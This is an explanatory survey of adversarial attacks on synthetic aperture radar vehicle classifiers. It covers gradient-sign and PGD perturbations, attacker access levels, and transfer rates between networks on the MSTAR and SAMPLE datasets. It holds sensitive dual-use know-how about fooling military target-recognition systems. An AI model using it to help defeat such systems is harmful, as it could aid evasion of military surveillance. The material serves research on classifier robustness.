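# Black-box, transferable and universal adversarial attacks on radar image target classifiers

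## What is a SAR target classifier, and what can an attacker know about it?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground with radio waves. The radar is carried by an aircraft or satellite and works day or night, in almost any weather. A computer turns the recorded echoes into an image. Armed forces use these images to find and identify vehicles. There have long been more images than people can examine, so researchers have worked for decades on automatic target recognition (ATR), in which a program identifies the vehicles. The SAR target classifier is the part of the program that takes a chip, a small image with one vehicle in the middle, and assigns the vehicle to one class from a fixed list.

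Most of these classifiers are now deep neural networks. As with networks that classify photographs, an attacker can make them give the wrong class by adding a small computed pattern, called a perturbation, to the image. An attacker can compute this pattern most easily with a copy of the network. A military operator will not hand one out, so much of the research concerns attackers without a copy. They compute the pattern on a network of their own, look for one fixed pattern that works on most images, or send images to the classifier and learn from its answers.

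### How a radar image of a vehicle arises

A radar sends out a pulse and records the echo, and the echo's delay gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Telling apart two objects at the same distance is harder, because fine detail across the beam needs a very large antenna. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses a small moving antenna instead. The archived encyclopedia article *Synthetic aperture radar* explains that the radar records echoes from many positions along the flight path, and signal processing combines them as if one long antenna had received them all. Sandia National Laboratories (2021) therefore describes SAR as a computed imaging technique.

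In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) worked out the radar settings behind MSTAR, the dataset of military vehicles used in most of this research. The centre frequency is 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of about 3 cm. The signal has a bandwidth B of 0.59 GHz, so the radar can distinguish points about 25 cm apart along the line of sight (roughly c/2B, where c is the speed of light). It can distinguish points about 31 cm apart across the line of sight, using echoes gathered over an arc of about three degrees.

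At this wavelength a vehicle does not look like a vehicle. A smooth metal plate acts as a mirror and usually throws the pulse off in some other direction. Where two or more surfaces meet at right angles, however, the pulse bounces from one to the other and most of its energy returns to the antenna, which is why such corners show up very bright, as Natural Resources Canada's *Target Interaction and Image Appearance* explains. Radar engineers speak of scattering centres, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, define as the dominant reflections from surfaces such as corners and flat plates. The standard model writes the whole echo E of a vehicle as a sum over N of them:

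E(f, φ) = E₁(f, φ) + E₂(f, φ) + … + E_N(f, φ)

where f is the frequency and φ the angle of view. Each term has its own strength, position, length and orientation. A three-sided corner gives a point, while a long edge or a cylinder gives a streak across several pixels.

The vehicle casts a shadow behind it, where the beam could not reach. It is surrounded by clutter, the return from grass, soil and stones. Each clutter pixel adds up the echoes of many small reflectors, which reinforce or cancel one another more or less at random. The result is speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the signal rather than adding to it. Speckle makes a real image look very different from its statistical average. It could be averaged out over several images, but there is usually only one image of the scene, as *Statistical characterization of scattering delay in synthetic aperture radar imaging* (2019) points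 out.

The bright points shift when the vehicle turns or when someone opens a hatch. SAMPLE is a US Air Force Research Laboratory dataset that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. Its developers had to match the position of doors, small hatches and loose equipment to within a few centimetres before the simulated echoes agreed with the real ones (*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*).

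### The task on MSTAR

MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, a US programme of the 1990s. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded it, and a Sandia radar collected the images. The dataset is still a key benchmark, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

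The images are in X-band (around 10 GHz), have a resolution of one foot and measure 128 by 128 pixels. They show each vehicle from all sides, in steps of about one degree. The usual task has ten classes: four armoured carriers (BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60, BTR70), two tanks (T62, T72), a self-propelled howitzer (2S1), an air defence vehicle (ZSU234), a truck (ZIL131) and a bulldozer (D7). Researchers train the classifier on 2,747 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on 2,425 images taken at 15 degrees.

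In the version of the MSTAR task that Peng and colleagues used, each class consists of a single vehicle with a known serial number, so the training and test images show the same vehicle from angles two degrees apart. Before training, they scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1 and cropped the images to 88 by 88 pixels. Eight common network designs then classified between 96.3 and 98.1 per cent of the test images correctly. High scores on MSTAR are easy to get, partly because the ground around a vehicle can reveal its class.

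### Adversarial examples and the budget

Let x be a chip, y its correct class and f the classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, while |δᵢⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel (i, j).

The image x + δ is the adversarial example. The perturbation budget ε limits the largest change to any single pixel. The size of that largest change is the maximum norm of δ, written l∞.

A common choice is ε = 16/255. The 255 comes from photographs, which store grey levels from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε is about 0.063, so a pixel at 0.30 can change to any value between 0.237 and 0.363. The same change is slight for a bright scattering centre at 0.90, but it can more than double the brightness of a patch of dark ground at 0.05 or reduce it to zero.

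Researchers disagree about whether a budget of this size hides the attack. *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* (2022), which has the same lead author as the scattering-model paper, describes images attacked with budgets of about this size as hard to pick out by eye without the originals for comparison. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing attacks on SAR classifiers often need visible distortions to work well. Its own attack warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.

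In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it differs only slightly from a clean image. He thinks visibility is the wrong thing to argue about. Researchers limit the size of the change so that the correct answer stays the same, which lets them score thousands of altered images without asking a person to label each one. He regards this exercise as a tool for basic research and warns against treating it as a model of a real security problem.

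One can instead limit the number of pixels that change, or the overall length of the perturbation. Peng and colleagues limited the number of artificial scattering centres an attacker could add to the image. When the attacker had full access to the victim model, the classifier under attack, adding one centre misled it on 53.7 per cent of images, averaged over eight networks, and adding three misled it on 87.2 per cent. Most work on transfer between models uses the maximum norm.

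An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, such as having the classifier report a tank as a truck. Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one particular wrong class out of nine. Goodfellow notes that an untargeted attack can be useless, for example when someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock is mistaken for another stranger. Most of the SAR results concern untargeted attacks.

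### One gradient-sign step, and many

To use the budget well, the attacker must know in which direction to push each pixel. Neural networks come with a ready means of finding out. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells, pixel by pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget at once:

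x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Suppose an image has three pixels with the values 0.80, 0.30 and 0.10, and a classifier computes s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5. It answers "tank" if s is positive and "truck" otherwise. Here s = 0.30, so it correctly answers "tank". The loss rises as s falls, so the step darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second, which gives 0.737, 0.363 and 0.037. Now s is about −0.08 and the answer is "truck". Each pixel changed by only 0.063, but all three changes lowered s, by a total of 0.063 × (2 + 3 + 1), or about 0.38.

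Random changes of the same size rarely change the answer. There are eight ways to move three pixels up or down by 0.063, and only one of them works. The advantage of choosing each pixel's direction over picking it at random grows with the size of the image. If all 7,744 pixels of an 88 by 88 chip have weights of equal size, moving every pixel in the right direction shifts the score 7,744 times as far as moving one pixel, whereas random moves mostly cancel and typically shift it only about 88 times as far, the square root of 7,744.

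The signs of a real network's gradient change as the image changes, because the network is not a simple weighted sum. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for this by taking many small steps, which increase the loss despite the method's name. After each step, it pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1, then recomputes the gradient. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, used ten steps of ε/8, which is 2/255 at the usual budget.

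Suppose in the example that the gradient points towards a darker first pixel at every step. After eight steps the pixel reaches its limit of 0.737, so the last two steps have no effect. Suppose also that the gradient's sign for the third pixel flips after six steps because the other two pixels have changed. The third pixel falls by 12/255, then rises by 8/255, ending at 0.084. One full-sized step would have left it at 0.037, because it would have used only the initial gradient.

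According to Peng and colleagues (2024), researchers first ran such algorithms on radar chips in 2020. The early work mostly used methods made for photographs and confirmed that SAR classifiers fail in much the same way. In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that adversarial examples transferred well from one SAR network to another, and Li and colleagues reported that simpler networks were harder to fool. Several groups also noticed that the wrong predictions were concentrated in a few classes. According to *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, all of these studies let the attacker use the same training data as the victim.

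### What the attacker has to work with

Both methods need a gradient, and an attacker without the victim's weights has to get it, or some substitute for it, from elsewhere. The possibilities run from most access to least:

1. **Weights.** The attacker holds the victim model and runs PGD on it directly. This is a white-box attack.
2. **Scores.** The attacker submits images to the victim model and receives a score or probability for every class, from which he can tell whether a small change has helped.
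3. **Labels only.** The reply contains just the winning class, so most small changes make no visible difference.
4. **The victim's training data.** There are no replies, but the attacker can train a surrogate model on the same images and attack that instead.
5. **Other real data.** The attacker has real radar images, but from a different collection.
6. **Simulated data only.** The attacker computes radar images from digital models of vehicles and trains the surrogate model on those.
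7. **No class list.** The attacker does not even know which types of vehicle the victim model distinguishes.

The order is rough, because an attacker who can query the classifier for labels but has no images is not clearly better off than one who has the training set but cannot query it. An attacker at any of the lower levels may also know the network's architecture. The levels can also combine. An attacker with query access can train a surrogate model to imitate the victim model's outputs, and Goodfellow points out that the transfer rate improves as the surrogate gets closer to the victim. An attacker with only his own data "relies somewhat on luck".

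Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that the upper of these levels do not fit a military radar, because nobody offers its target classifier as a cloud service and its owner guards both the model and the real images it was trained on. The attacker does know his own vehicles and the ground they stand on. He can also estimate the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing angle from intelligence and from the signals he receives, and use all of this to simulate images. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that operators protect their systems as carefully as they should, and the paper has no evidence on how well they do. A leak or a captured aircraft would put the attacker several levels higher.

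Simulated images are a poorer starting point than they may appear. A program makes them by computing how a radar pulse interacts with a digital model of the vehicle, usually with approximate methods because exact ones would take too long. The simulated ground is flat and empty, and the vehicle has no dents, dirt or small manufacturing variations. The SAMPLE developers removed every difference between simulated and real images that they could control, but a network that scored almost perfectly on real images after training on real ones still did far worse on them after training on simulated ones.

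Level seven has had less attention. Peng and colleagues (2024) mention it as a more challenging case, in which the attacker cannot match his images to the victim's one by one and would have to use a universal perturbation. The experiment in *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* comes close to it. Its surrogate models were trained on ten simulated objects from only seven types of vehicle, so their classes cannot have matched MSTAR's ten.

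Papers use "black-box" for nearly every level of access below the first. Goodfellow complained in 2018 that the term was used inconsistently and asked researchers to specify the access they allow. In the scattering-model paper, for example, the "black-box" victim has a different design from the surrogate model but was trained on the same MSTAR images, which is level four. The introduction to *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack*, from the same year and the same lead author, lists training data as part of what a white-box attacker has. It calls both query and transfer attacks "black-box" and reserves "fully black-box" for attacks that use only simulated data. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of cognitive radars, which adapt to their surroundings, uses "black-box" for transfer to nine other models. A "black-box" success rate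 therefore means little unless one knows which data trained the surrogate model.

### How researchers count success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the victim model misclassifies. Work on universal perturbations more often gives the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted class changes. The two can differ. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 300 of those. Of the 100 images it already got wrong, the attack accidentally corrects 20, moves 30 to a different wrong class and leaves 50 unchanged. The success rate over all images is 38 per cent, because it includes the 80 original errors that are still wrong. Over the images that were right before the attack, it is 33 per cent. The fooling ratio is 35 per cent.

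Researchers can avoid the problem by using only images that every model classifies correctly before the attack, which makes the three figures equal. In both 2022 papers, Peng's group used 1,000 MSTAR test images, 100 from each class, that all eight networks classified correctly. For the 2024 paper, the group counted every image in SAMPLE's public set of 1,345 real and simulated pairs. The victim models were at least 99.78 per cent accurate there, so images misclassified before the attack hardly affect the results. However, the group had trained those models on the same images it then attacked, because it thought the dataset was too small to hold any back.

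An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with the error rate under random noise, because some networks make mistakes on any disturbance of the image. Only the errors beyond that baseline can be attributed to the attack. On SAMPLE, uniform noise at 16/255 caused errors on 0.13 per cent of images and Gaussian noise on 0.02 per cent. PGD on a surrogate model trained on the same real data caused errors on 51.87 per cent on average across the other networks.

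Noise did far more damage on MSTAR. The appendix to *An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* gives the following fooling ratios, in per cent at 16/255, first for uniform noise and then for one fixed perturbation computed on simulated images.

| Victim model | Uniform noise | Fixed perturbation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 24.5 | 68.2 | 43.7 |
| VGG11 | 6.4 | 51.2 | 44.8 |
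| ResNet50 | 2.6 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| DenseNet121 | 62.9 | 79.6 | 16.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 30.6 |
| AConvNet | 0.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 72.9 | 76.6 | 3.7 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.2 | 43.0 | 42.8 |

The perturbation averages 62.4 per cent and the noise 26.7 per cent. ShuffleNetV2 has the second-highest perturbation figure, but it did almost as badly on plain noise, so its result is hardly evidence of an attack. The much lower perturbation figures for AConvNet and SqueezeNet are better evidence, because noise barely affected those two networks.

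Even this control somewhat favours the attacker. Most values in uniform noise fall well short of the maximum it shares with the perturbation, while a computed perturbation can push every pixel to that limit. Noise needs a budget of about 28/255 to carry as much energy as a perturbation that changes every pixel by 16/255. At 24/255, still below that equal-energy level, uniform noise changed 85.1 per cent of ShuffleNetV2's answers, more than the computed perturbation did at 16/255.

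## How often does an attack on one model fool another trained on the same data?

Random noise barely affects classifiers trained on SAMPLE, so the dataset is well suited to measuring how well plain PGD transfers between networks trained on the same real images. This setting favors the attacker. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of simulated physical attacks, points out that the surrogate and victim may not have similar training data, and that differences can weaken transfer.

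### Three surrogates and eleven victims

Peng and colleagues (2024) trained eleven networks on SAMPLE's 1,345 real images, which they cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. The images show ten vehicles, each of a different type, from directions between 10 and 80 degrees.

Nine of the eleven models are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and combine the results to detect larger and larger shapes. They range from AConvNet, a small network made for radar images, to VGG16, a far larger one made for photographs. The other two, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer, cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

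The surrogates were ResNet-18, ConvNeXt and ResNet-34, a deeper version of ResNet-18. The first two are also among the eleven victims. The table gives the attack success rates for PGD at 16/255, in per cent. Parameters are the numbers a network adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Victim model | Parameters (millions) | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-34 surrogate | ConvNeXt surrogate |
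|---|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 0.12 | 51.5 | 40.2 | 30.6 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.35 | 53.1 | 49.1 | 48.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 | 55.3 | 48.6 | 49.6 |
| RegNet | 3.9 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| EfficientNet | 4.0 | 60.2 | 52.6 | 79.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 52.8 | 42.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 99.6 (itself) | 55.3 | 33.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 18.9 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 27.8 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 99.9 (itself) |
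| Vision Transformer | 28.4 | 60.5 | 62.8 | 59.0 |
| VGG16 | 134 | 48.7 | 48.4 | 41.9 |
| Average, without itself | | 51.9 | 49.6 | 53.4 |

PGD on ResNet-18 fools that network on 99.6 per cent of the images but fools the other ten networks on an average of only 51.9 per cent, ranging from 28.6 per cent for Swin to 61.9 per cent for DenseNet-121. Methods designed for transfer raise the average to nearly 80 per cent. Using a surrogate trained on simulated images cuts the PGD average by about half.

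The 99.6 per cent is a white-box result, because the surrogate and the victim are the same trained network. The experiment does not include an attack from one ResNet-18 on another trained from a different random start, so the results cannot show how much knowing the victim's architecture alone helps an attacker. The closest case is ResNet-34 against ResNet-18, at 55.3 per cent.

The experiment also had no held-out images, so the attacked images were ones used in training. This may make the victim more certain of the right answer and so harder to fool, or it may make the two networks more alike and so help the attacker. Nobody can tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

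### Which networks fool which

Perturbations made against ConvNeXt transfer much less evenly than those made against ResNet-18. They fool Swin on all 1,345 images, slightly more often than they fool ConvNeXt itself, and EfficientNet on 79.3 per cent. They fool ResNet-18 and AConvNet on only about a third of the images.

The direction of the attack matters too. Attacks made on ResNet-18 fool ConvNeXt on 42.0 per cent of the images, while attacks made on ConvNeXt fool ResNet-18 on 33.1 per cent. The gap of about nine points is not huge, and the group tested no other pair in both directions. Still, transfer cannot depend only on how similar two networks are, because their similarity is the same in both directions.

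Attacks do not always transfer best between similar architectures. ResNet-34 differs from ResNet-18 mainly in having more layers, yet attacks made on it fool ResNet-18 less often (55.3 per cent) than they fool the Vision Transformer (62.8 per cent), which works on quite different principles. Whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer does not predict much either. Attacks from all three surrogates fool the Vision Transformer at about the same rate, between 59 and 63 per cent, whereas attacks from both ResNets fool Swin, also a transformer, less often than any other victim.

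ConvNeXt and Swin, the pair with perfect transfer, are on opposite sides of that division, but they share a design history. ConvNeXt's designers started with a ResNet and changed it step by step to resemble Swin. Both networks first divide the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, so an attack pattern that suits this grid may work on both. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the high rate on EfficientNet, which has no such grid.

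Attacks also transfer best between related networks in some other fields. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tests networks that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. PGD's average success rate was 88.1 per cent against the network used to create the attack, but only 4.4 per cent against the others. The highest rate between two different networks was 26.6 per cent, for a pair with the same encoder, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. The rate for that pair in the reverse direction was 12.8 per cent. *STROKE* (2026), which attacks general image classifiers by covering about 2 per cent of the picture, found moderate transfer between related convolutional networks and less between convolutional networks and transformers.

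The 4.4 per cent for change detection is a reason not to treat SAMPLE's 50 per cent as a general property of neural networks, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and their measures of success differ. Attacks may transfer often on SAMPLE because networks have few different ways to tell apart ten vehicles in small, centred chips, but nobody has shown this.

### The earlier figures from MSTAR

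Chen and colleagues reported higher fooling rates in the first large comparison, *An Empirical Study of Adversarial Examples on Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification* (2021). They ran four attacks on eight networks and six datasets, some optical and some radar. The attacks had fooling rates above 98 per cent in all 48 combinations of network and dataset. The paper also gives an average fooling rate of 76.01 per cent for radar images.

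The second figure is presumably the average for transfer between networks. It cannot be an average of the first set, since every rate in that set is above 98 per cent. The transfer interpretation also fits the paper's conclusion, which connects the radar results with the threat to other classification models, according to the Chinese-language reading notes *《An empirical study of adversarial examples on remote sensing image scene classification》论文阅读*.

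According to the same notes, the two radar datasets were MSTAR and SEN1-2. SEN1-2 consists of satellite images of landscapes in 49 classes, so the 76 per cent figure covers landscapes as well as vehicles. Chen's group also measured perturbations by their overall length instead of the largest change to a pixel. For both reasons, one cannot conclude from the 76 and 52 per cent figures that transfer is stronger on MSTAR than on SAMPLE. The later work does confirm that an attack on one SAR network often fools another trained on the same data.

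Chen and colleagues, among others, found that the wrong answers were concentrated in a few classes, and in their tests these classes were the same for every network and attack. An attacker might therefore use his surrogate model to guess which class the victim will report after a successful attack, even though he did not aim for a particular one. The success rate does not measure how well such a guess would work, because two networks can both misclassify an image but choose different wrong classes.

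### Do simpler networks resist better?

Also in 2021, Li and colleagues reported that simpler networks were harder to fool. A network can be simple because it is small or because its layers form a plain sequence, and the later evidence differs between these two kinds of simplicity.

The SAMPLE results give the claim about size some support. Attacks from ResNet-18 fool the six smallest victims at rates that rise in order of size, from 51.5 per cent for AConvNet to 61.9 per cent for DenseNet-121. AConvNet is also the hardest network for ConvNeXt to fool and the second hardest for ResNet-34. But the pattern does not hold among the larger networks. VGG16 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as AConvNet, yet ResNet-18 fools it slightly less often than it fools AConvNet.

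With 1,345 images, a rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of images alone. Neighbouring networks in the series of six differ by one to four points. Another training run could also change these differences, and the paper gives only one result for each pair. The low rates for AConvNet against ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt are therefore better evidence than the order of the six networks.

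VGG and DenseNet are useful for comparing structures because VGG is a plain stack of layers, while DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later ones. In the SAMPLE experiment, attacks made on each of the three surrogates fooled VGG16 less often than DenseNet-121, although the difference for ConvNeXt was under one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with white-box attacks on MSTAR. PGD succeeded on 78.1 per cent of the images for VGG and 66.0 per cent for DenseNet, and VGG did worse under all nine attacks they tried.

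These results need not contradict each other, because a network can be weak against a white-box attack and fairly strong against a transfer attack. On SAMPLE, ConvNeXt fails almost completely against attacks computed on itself but withstands most of those computed on ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues' set-up also seems to differ in important ways. Their white-box PGD averaged only 73 per cent over eight networks, and they give no value for ε.

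So Li's claim holds at most as a tendency among small networks with ordinary training. It does not extend to adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from attacked images as well as clean ones. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of fast and robust SAR classifiers, notes that adversarial training often requires wider or deeper networks because the task is harder to learn. A small network chosen for its resistance to transfer might therefore be harder to defend with adversarial training.

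### Vehicle, shadow and background

In the SAMPLE experiment, the attacker could change every pixel. *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks that can change only part of the image. The group, at Korea University, trained eight convolutional networks on MSTAR, with VGG16 as the surrogate and AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception, MobileNet, ResNet-50, ResNeXt and ShuffleNet as the victims.

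They used SARBake, a public set of outlines for MSTAR, to divide the images into vehicle, shadow and background (which they call "speckle"). They computed perturbations for one region at a time with four methods. The fast gradient sign method and PGD both had a budget of 8/255. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack have no fixed budget and search for a very small change that is enough to alter the answer. For each class, they selected 100 altered images that fooled VGG16 and counted how many also fooled each victim.

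On average across the four methods and seven victim models, changes to the background succeeded on 33.3 per cent of the images, changes to the shadow on 8.6 per cent and changes to the vehicle on 4.9 per cent. This is a problem for an adversary, who can alter his own vehicle more easily than the ground around it. Changing the vehicle and shadow together worked better than changing the vehicle alone.

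Kim and colleagues attribute the order to overfitting. They argue that the vehicle contains the most information about the class, so a perturbation there fits the surrogate closely and loses its effect on other models. In one example, perturbing the whole image of a howitzer makes both VGG16 and AlexNet classify it as a T62 tank. When they perturb only the vehicle, VGG16 still classifies it as a T62, but AlexNet classifies it correctly with full confidence.

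However, the regions also differ greatly in size, and the paper describes no control for this. A tank seven metres long and three and a half wide covers some 600 pixels at MSTAR's spacing of about 20 cm, or roughly 4 per cent of a full chip, while the background covers many times that number. Since the budget limits the change to each pixel, a region with more pixels allows a larger total change, and altering the background could have the larger effect even if each of its pixels mattered much less. The shadow may have the same advantage over the vehicle, because at a depression angle of 15 degrees a vehicle 2.3 metres high casts a shadow between eight and nine metres long. A fair test would compare the vehicle with a patch of background of equal area.

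In the howitzer example, the attack on the vehicle may have failed on AlexNet because it was weak, not because it was overfitted to the surrogate, VGG16. It barely succeeded on VGG16 itself, which gave T62 a probability of only 0.58 after the change to the vehicle, compared with 1.0 after the change to the whole image.

The choice of attack method supports the same conclusion. For the gradient-sign method and PGD, changing the whole image instead of only the vehicle raised the success rate by 61 points (apparently percentage points, judging by the scale of the paper's chart). For DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the difference was about 2 points. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of steps in the last two methods, which they think caused more overfitting. But these methods also look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and a perturbation that only just crosses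 the surrogate's boundary between two classes may not cross another network's boundary if it lies elsewhere.

Combining the differences with the 4.9 per cent for the vehicle gives an average of about 36.5 per cent for the whole image across all four methods. Attacking the background alone achieved 33.3 per cent, so leaving out the vehicle and the shadow lowered the rate by only about 3 percentage points.

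The gradient-sign method and PGD must have averaged at least 61 per cent on the whole image, more than PGD achieved from any surrogate on SAMPLE at twice the budget. This may be partly because Kim's group counted only perturbations that had already fooled the surrogate. The choice of victims may also have contributed, since AlexNet, DenseNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet are among the designs that made many errors under plain noise in the 2022 experiment on MSTAR, though at 16/255. Without a noise test at 8/255, one cannot tell how much of the 61 per cent is due to transfer and how much to fragile networks.

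### One unknown victim

Researchers average success rates over victim models to compare attacks. An attacker who faces a single classifier needs the rate for that classifier, but does not know which row of the table applies. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the average is 51.9 per cent, but the rate against the attacker's target could be 28.6 or 61.9 per cent.

The difference grows if the victim's operator uses several images of the same vehicle. Suppose the system classifies three images and an attack succeeds if at least two are misclassified. If errors are independent, a rate of 28.6 per cent per image becomes about 20 per cent for the three together, while 61.9 per cent becomes about 67 per cent. Errors on similar views of one vehicle are unlikely to be independent, so the real difference may be smaller.

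Choosing the surrogate with the highest average fooling rate can be a mistake. ConvNeXt has the highest average of the three, 53.4 per cent, but it fools only three of its ten victims more than half the time, while ResNet-18 does so with seven of ten. ConvNeXt's lead depends on one victim, Swin. Without it, ConvNeXt's average drops to 48.2 per cent and ResNet-18's rises to 54.5 per cent. If the attacker cares most about the worst case, the choice hardly matters, because each surrogate has at least one victim that it fools on only about 30 per cent of the images.

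An attacker who knew the victim's architecture could choose a surrogate by training a network of the same design on the shared data and testing attacks from each surrogate on it. For the nine victims that are not surrogates, using the best of the three surrogates for each gives an average of 63.3 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for using ConvNeXt throughout. This somewhat overstates the gain, because it assumes that the test network would respond exactly as the real victim does.

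The average also depends on which networks the researchers included. Peng and colleagues chose well-known designs from 2015 to 2022, and there is no reason to think that fielded classifiers have the same mix of designs. Neither their experiment nor Kim's includes a SAR foundation model, a large network trained first on many radar images and then on the target classes. Zhang and colleagues more recently tested the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and Swin on MSTAR, but they report success rates only for white-box attacks.

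An attacker who knew the exact success rate against his victim still wouldn't know whether a particular image would fool it. A rate of 52 per cent on each of several networks could mean that the same images fool them all, or that different images fool each one. In the first case, the attacker could find the good images by trying them on a few networks of his own. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Katzir and Elovici (2021), working outside radar, found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to a model the attacker had not seen.

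## Why do attacks transfer, and how much do methods designed for transfer add?

There is a fairly good explanation of why many adversarial images fool an unseen network, but predicting whether a particular one will is very hard. The attacker changes the image in a direction that raises the surrogate's loss. If the same change also raises the victim's loss, even by less, a large enough perturbation can make the victim misclassify the image.

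### The gain from a step on the surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the size of this effect with a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss at the original image and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A perturbation δ raises the victim's loss by about δ · g, which means multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the results. One gradient-sign step on the surrogate uses δ = ε · sign(ĝ), while a white-box attacker can use the signs of g itself. The gains in the victim's loss are therefore

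transfer: ε · (g · sign(ĝ))

white-box: ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … )

Suppose an image has three pixels, the surrogate's gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and the victim's is (1, −2, −1). The transfer step brightens the first and third pixels by ε and darkens the second by ε, which raises the victim's loss by ε × (1 + 2 − 1), or 2ε. A white-box step would darken the third pixel instead of brightening it, and raise the loss by ε × (1 + 2 + 1), or 4ε. At the usual budget of 16/255, the transfer attack raises the loss by about 0.13 and the white-box attack by about 0.25.

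The attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, but its effect also depends on the size of the victim's gradient at each pixel. Three of the victim's four units of gradient are on pixels where the signs agree. The fourth works against the attack and cancels one of the three. In general, if a share p of the victim's gradient is on pixels with matching signs, the transfer attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of the white-box attack, which means no effect at p = 0.5.

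If the two networks swap roles, the step follows the signs of (1, −2, −1). The new victim's loss then rises by ε × (2 + 1 − 0.5), which is 71 per cent of the white-box gain. Attacks can transfer better in one direction than in the other between the same two networks, as they did between ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt on SAMPLE.

When the budget limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel, the ratio of the two gains is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. It is 0.62 in the example and has the same value in both directions, so it only roughly predicts the effect of a sign step.

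A transfer attack may work even if the surrogate's gradient signs agree with the victim's only slightly more than chance. In the scattering-model paper, Peng and colleagues took one gradient-sign step directly on each of eight MSTAR networks, with a budget of only about 1.3/255, and fooled them on 46.3 per cent of the images on average. A transfer attack at 16/255 has about twelve times that budget. To a first approximation, it can match their result if it is a twelfth as effective per unit of budget, which requires the signs to agree on 54 per cent of the victim's gradient. This estimate is crude because the gradient changes over a step of that size. The average also covers a wide range, from 4.9 per cent for AConvNet to 89.1 per cent for MobileNetV2.

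### Smooth surrogates

The gradient at the starting image describes the loss only near that image. Most attacks take many steps, and if the surrogate's loss has many small local maxima, they can reach one that no other network has. Demontis and colleagues estimate this risk by training the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data and measuring how much its loss at a given image varies. A large variance suggests that the attack is exploiting a peculiarity of one training run.

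They tested the idea on handwritten eights and nines. For each of several kinds of classifier, including small neural networks, they trained a simple and a complex version, mostly by changing the strength of regularization (a training penalty that keeps the learned function simple). They trained the victims on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900. Over ten repetitions, attacks made using the simpler surrogates caused more errors in other classifiers, a statistically significant difference for each kind. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth had little effect.

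Simpler victims were also harder to fool. Within each kind of model, the simpler version had smaller gradients, so the same perturbation budget raised its loss by less. This gives some theoretical support to Li's claim that simpler SAR networks are harder to fool, but only when comparing versions of the same design. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity or gradient size across different learning algorithms. AConvNet and VGG16 differ in so many ways that there is little reason to expect their parameter counts alone to predict much, and on SAMPLE they did not.

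*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) studies smoothness and gradient similarity in larger networks, using small colour photographs. It finds fewer local peaks of the loss in smoother models and interprets this as lower model complexity. The two ResNets are the obvious pair to compare among the SAMPLE surrogates. Against the ten victims attacked with both, the shallower ResNet-18 averaged 51.9 per cent and ResNet-34 averaged 49.0. The difference has the expected sign, but it is small and comes from one training run of each network.

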